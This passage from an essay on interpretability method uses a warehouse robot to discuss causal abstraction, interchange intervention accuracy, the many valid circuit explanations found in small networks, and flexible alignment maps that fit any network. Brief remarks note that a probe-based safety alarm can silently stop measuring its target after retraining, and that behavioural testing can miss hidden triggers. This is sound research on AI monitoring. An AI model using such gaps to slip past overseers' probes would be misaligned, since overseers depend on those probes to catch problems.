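An early version of this definition appears in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, which requires a match only for a stated set of interventions. For a gas, the set might include heating. A physicist could work out how heating changes the motion of every molecule and then compute the new temperature and pressure, or calculate them directly. The two models are consistent if she gets the same result both ways.

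A simple model of the robot might have three variables: what the camera saw, the belief about the left aisle, and the turn. To test it, a researcher runs the robot once after it has seen an empty left aisle and once after it has seen a box there. She then takes the activations that supposedly hold the belief in the second run and copies them into the first. In the model, changing the belief from "empty" to "box" changes the turn from right to left, so the robot should now turn left. The share of such swaps that match the prediction is called interchange intervention accuracy. The experiments that patched beliefs in small transformers used a closely related test.

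Trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own units, so researchers usually recombine the activations with an alignment map before looking for the variable. The most common map is a rotation. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that had learned to say whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for example whether both pairs match. Researchers could not find a group of units that stood for "the first pair matches", but after rotating the activations they found coordinates that did.

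A researcher can get a high score without locating the variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under matching interventions even when no one knows where the detailed model represents each high-level variable. To settle that, a researcher has to assign each high-level variable its own block of low-level variables.

### A test for a candidate macrovariable

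A researcher who thinks she has found the robot's belief about the left aisle could test it in six steps:

1. Propose the variable. Before looking at the test data, write down how to compute it from the activations, what should change it and what it should change.
2. Check closure. See whether the rest of the activations help to forecast its next value, once its present value and the next camera image are known.
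3. Intervene. Set it to a new value in several different ways. If the robot's turn depends on which activations she changed, the variable has the same defect as total cholesterol.
4. Repeat the whole analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture.
5. Try rival variables, such as the brightness of the aisle or a general habit of turning right.
6. Train the robot again from different starting weights, and see whether the same procedure finds a variable with the same role.

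The untrained network serves as a control because many methods find structure that training did not produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The 2025 paper similarly reports that a probe on the activations of BERT, a language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones with some success even when BERT's weights were random. An untrained network still passes along information about its input, as in the experiments on interacting agents.

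Comparing selected neurons with random ones can fail to rule out rival explanations of what the selected neurons do. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model ten questions about capital cities and selected the 12 neurons that mattered most. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The neurons therefore probably provided a constant signal that the model depended on, rather than information about the particular capital.

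### Many explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests of this kind lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simpler logic gates can be combined to compute XOR in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, or subnetwork, inside it.

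Eighty-five circuits in one network computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500. A search in the other direction started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. It found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

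Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 by the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding more than four gates did not reduce it significantly further. This gives some hope that agents will have fewer possible explanations, since they usually have to do many things with the same network.

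For many purposes, an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the network, a view that Méloux and colleagues take seriously. All 85 circuits predict the network's output on the tested inputs. But the parts of the network that count as important differ between circuits, so an engineer who relied on one circuit could watch or repair the wrong part. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, since Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single one out.

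Yavuz's second experiment addresses another reply, that the networks were toys. It suggests that the problem also occurs in real language models, although it tested groups of neurons and did not look for whole algorithms. It used two-step questions, such as who the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King* is (Scar). When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question of who the main character is, the model answered "Simba".

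Across three models, this kind of swap made the model favour the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while swapping random neurons never did. In 17 of those 28 cases, the 12 neurons contained two non-overlapping subsets, each of which was enough on its own to have this effect. This was more common when the model had been unsure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for "unsure" after seeing some of the results.

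*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations might pass. The evidence may be too weak to choose between them, in which case it helps to restrict the explanations a researcher will consider. Or the network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour, which only more targeted interventions can reveal. If the warehouse robot stores its belief twice, two researchers could each find a different copy and both be right. Disabling either copy alone would not change the robot's turn, but disabling both would.

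### Maps that fit anything

The result also depends on which alignment maps a researcher allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the same task. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

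The proof assumes that every input produces its own pattern of activations. A complicated enough map can then identify the input from the pattern and calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs. After an intervention, it can pick activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer, so the map does the computation attributed to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. When the task was to compare two pairs, flexible nonlinear maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on networks with random weights. They then tested language models on a sentence-completion task. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". Nonlinear maps scored 100% on untrained language models. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the maps could still align them with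 an algorithm for it.

However, the maps had low accuracy on test sentences that shared no names with the training sentences. Rotations also followed the model's real ability more closely during training. The researchers were inclined to see this as support for linear maps but said they couldn't justify the intuition formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

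Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different lesson from it. They grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map provides a way to control it, but they argue that not every such claim explains much. People nearly always want to know what a system will do in untested cases, and a contrived map gives little help with those. If a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces by judging each pair "same" or "different", we expect the child to manage arrows too. A good alignment map should support similar predictions. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would do on new versions of a task.

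This is the right requirement, and it is stricter than limiting researchers to linear maps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false variables. Suppose one of the robot's activations is +1 on a light floor and −1 on a dark one, and has no effect on steering. A second activation steers the robot, turning it left when positive, and is −0.5 on both floors. A researcher defines a variable as the sum of the two activations and copies its value from a run on the light floor into a run on the dark floor. The sum has to rise by 2, and the change is split equally, so each activation rises by 1. The steering activation becomes +0.5 and the robot turns left. The robot seems to use the colour of the floor to decide where to go, but the researcher created that connection by combining the two activations into one variable.

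The paper reports a case like this in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. People usually add 27 and 64 by carrying a one from the units to the tens, so the researchers looked for a "carry" variable. They couldn't find one using rotations, but a slightly more flexible linear map gave them a variable that changed the tens digit as expected. When they removed the two dimensions the map had used, however, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, so it hardly relied on those dimensions. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was also at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, whereas the two directions could be aligned for a variable the model did use.

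A researcher testing the robot should therefore also delete the supposed belief and see whether ordinary performance suffers. This check isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

### What is lost and what remains

If no variable passes, the first loss is a stable target for monitoring. Suppose the warehouse installs an alarm that uses a probe for "a person is in this aisle". If routine retraining rotates the network's latent space, the old probe will no longer measure the same thing, but it will still produce a number every second. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety, and an alarm like this could easily create it. With an identified variable, engineers would have a procedure for finding it again after retraining.

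Comparisons between agents also become weak. Thermometer readings mean the same thing in two different tanks, but if researchers fit separate probes to two robots and get scores of 0.7 and 0.9, they can't conclude that the second robot is more confident. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment map is not unique even between one detailed model and one simple model. Researchers can still compare what the robots do, but two robots that behave alike in every test may do so for different reasons.

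The engineer also can't separate the robot's beliefs from its preferences, so she can't tell how to correct a mistake. If the robot turned right because it wrongly believed the left aisle was empty, she should improve its camera or make it look twice. If it turned right because it had learned to avoid boxes, a better camera would help it avoid them more reliably and leave the problem in place.

The same difficulty affects a proposal by Da Costa and colleagues for aligning AI with people. They suggest that an agent should infer another agent's model of the world, which in active inference includes the other agent's preferences, and then act to fulfil them. Suppose a warehouse worker always expects the lift to be broken. A robot that can't distinguish her expectations from her preferences might try to keep it broken.

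An engineer can still predict behaviour without identifying any internal variable. She can record thousands of turns and forecast the next one, and she can run a copy of the network on any image. These forecasts are reliable as long as the warehouse stays roughly the same, but they are unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger that the tests never activated.

Circuit-level accounts are also still possible. A researcher can show that a certain subnetwork is enough to produce the turn without knowing what each part represents or whether another subnetwork would do as well. Local interventions remain useful too. Yavuz's swaps still worked when the question was rephrased, but they had much weaker effects on other questions. That may be enough to correct one specific mistake, but it doesn't provide a general way to change what a robot believes about aisles.

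### "None named", "none found" and "none exists"

Critics and defenders of the free energy principle sometimes misunderstand each other because "there are no macrovariables" can mean three things. The first is that the theory doesn't name any macrovariables for particular brains or trained networks. This is correct, and defenders who leave the choice of generative model to the modeller have more or less conceded it. But it is a fact about the theory. People also had to invent thermometers before they could develop thermodynamics, and researchers can still look for macrovariables that the free energy principle doesn't name.

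"Without identified macrovariables" can also mean that nobody has found any. Whether that is true depends on the system and on how hard people have looked. It isn't true of every system, because researchers have found belief states in small token-predicting transformers. It is closer to true of deep active-inference agents, but mainly because few people have looked.

The strongest claim is that no such variable exists, and failed searches are poor evidence for it. Rotations failed to find a carry in Llama, but the model might still carry in a way that rotations can't reveal. The claim also needs a limit on the permitted maps, because without one, Sutter and Minder's theorem guarantees that some map will match a network to almost any algorithm, including one with a variable called "belief". A researcher who knew enough about the system could defend the claim for a restricted class of maps.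 A simple example is the fire-alarm robot that stores only the number 9.
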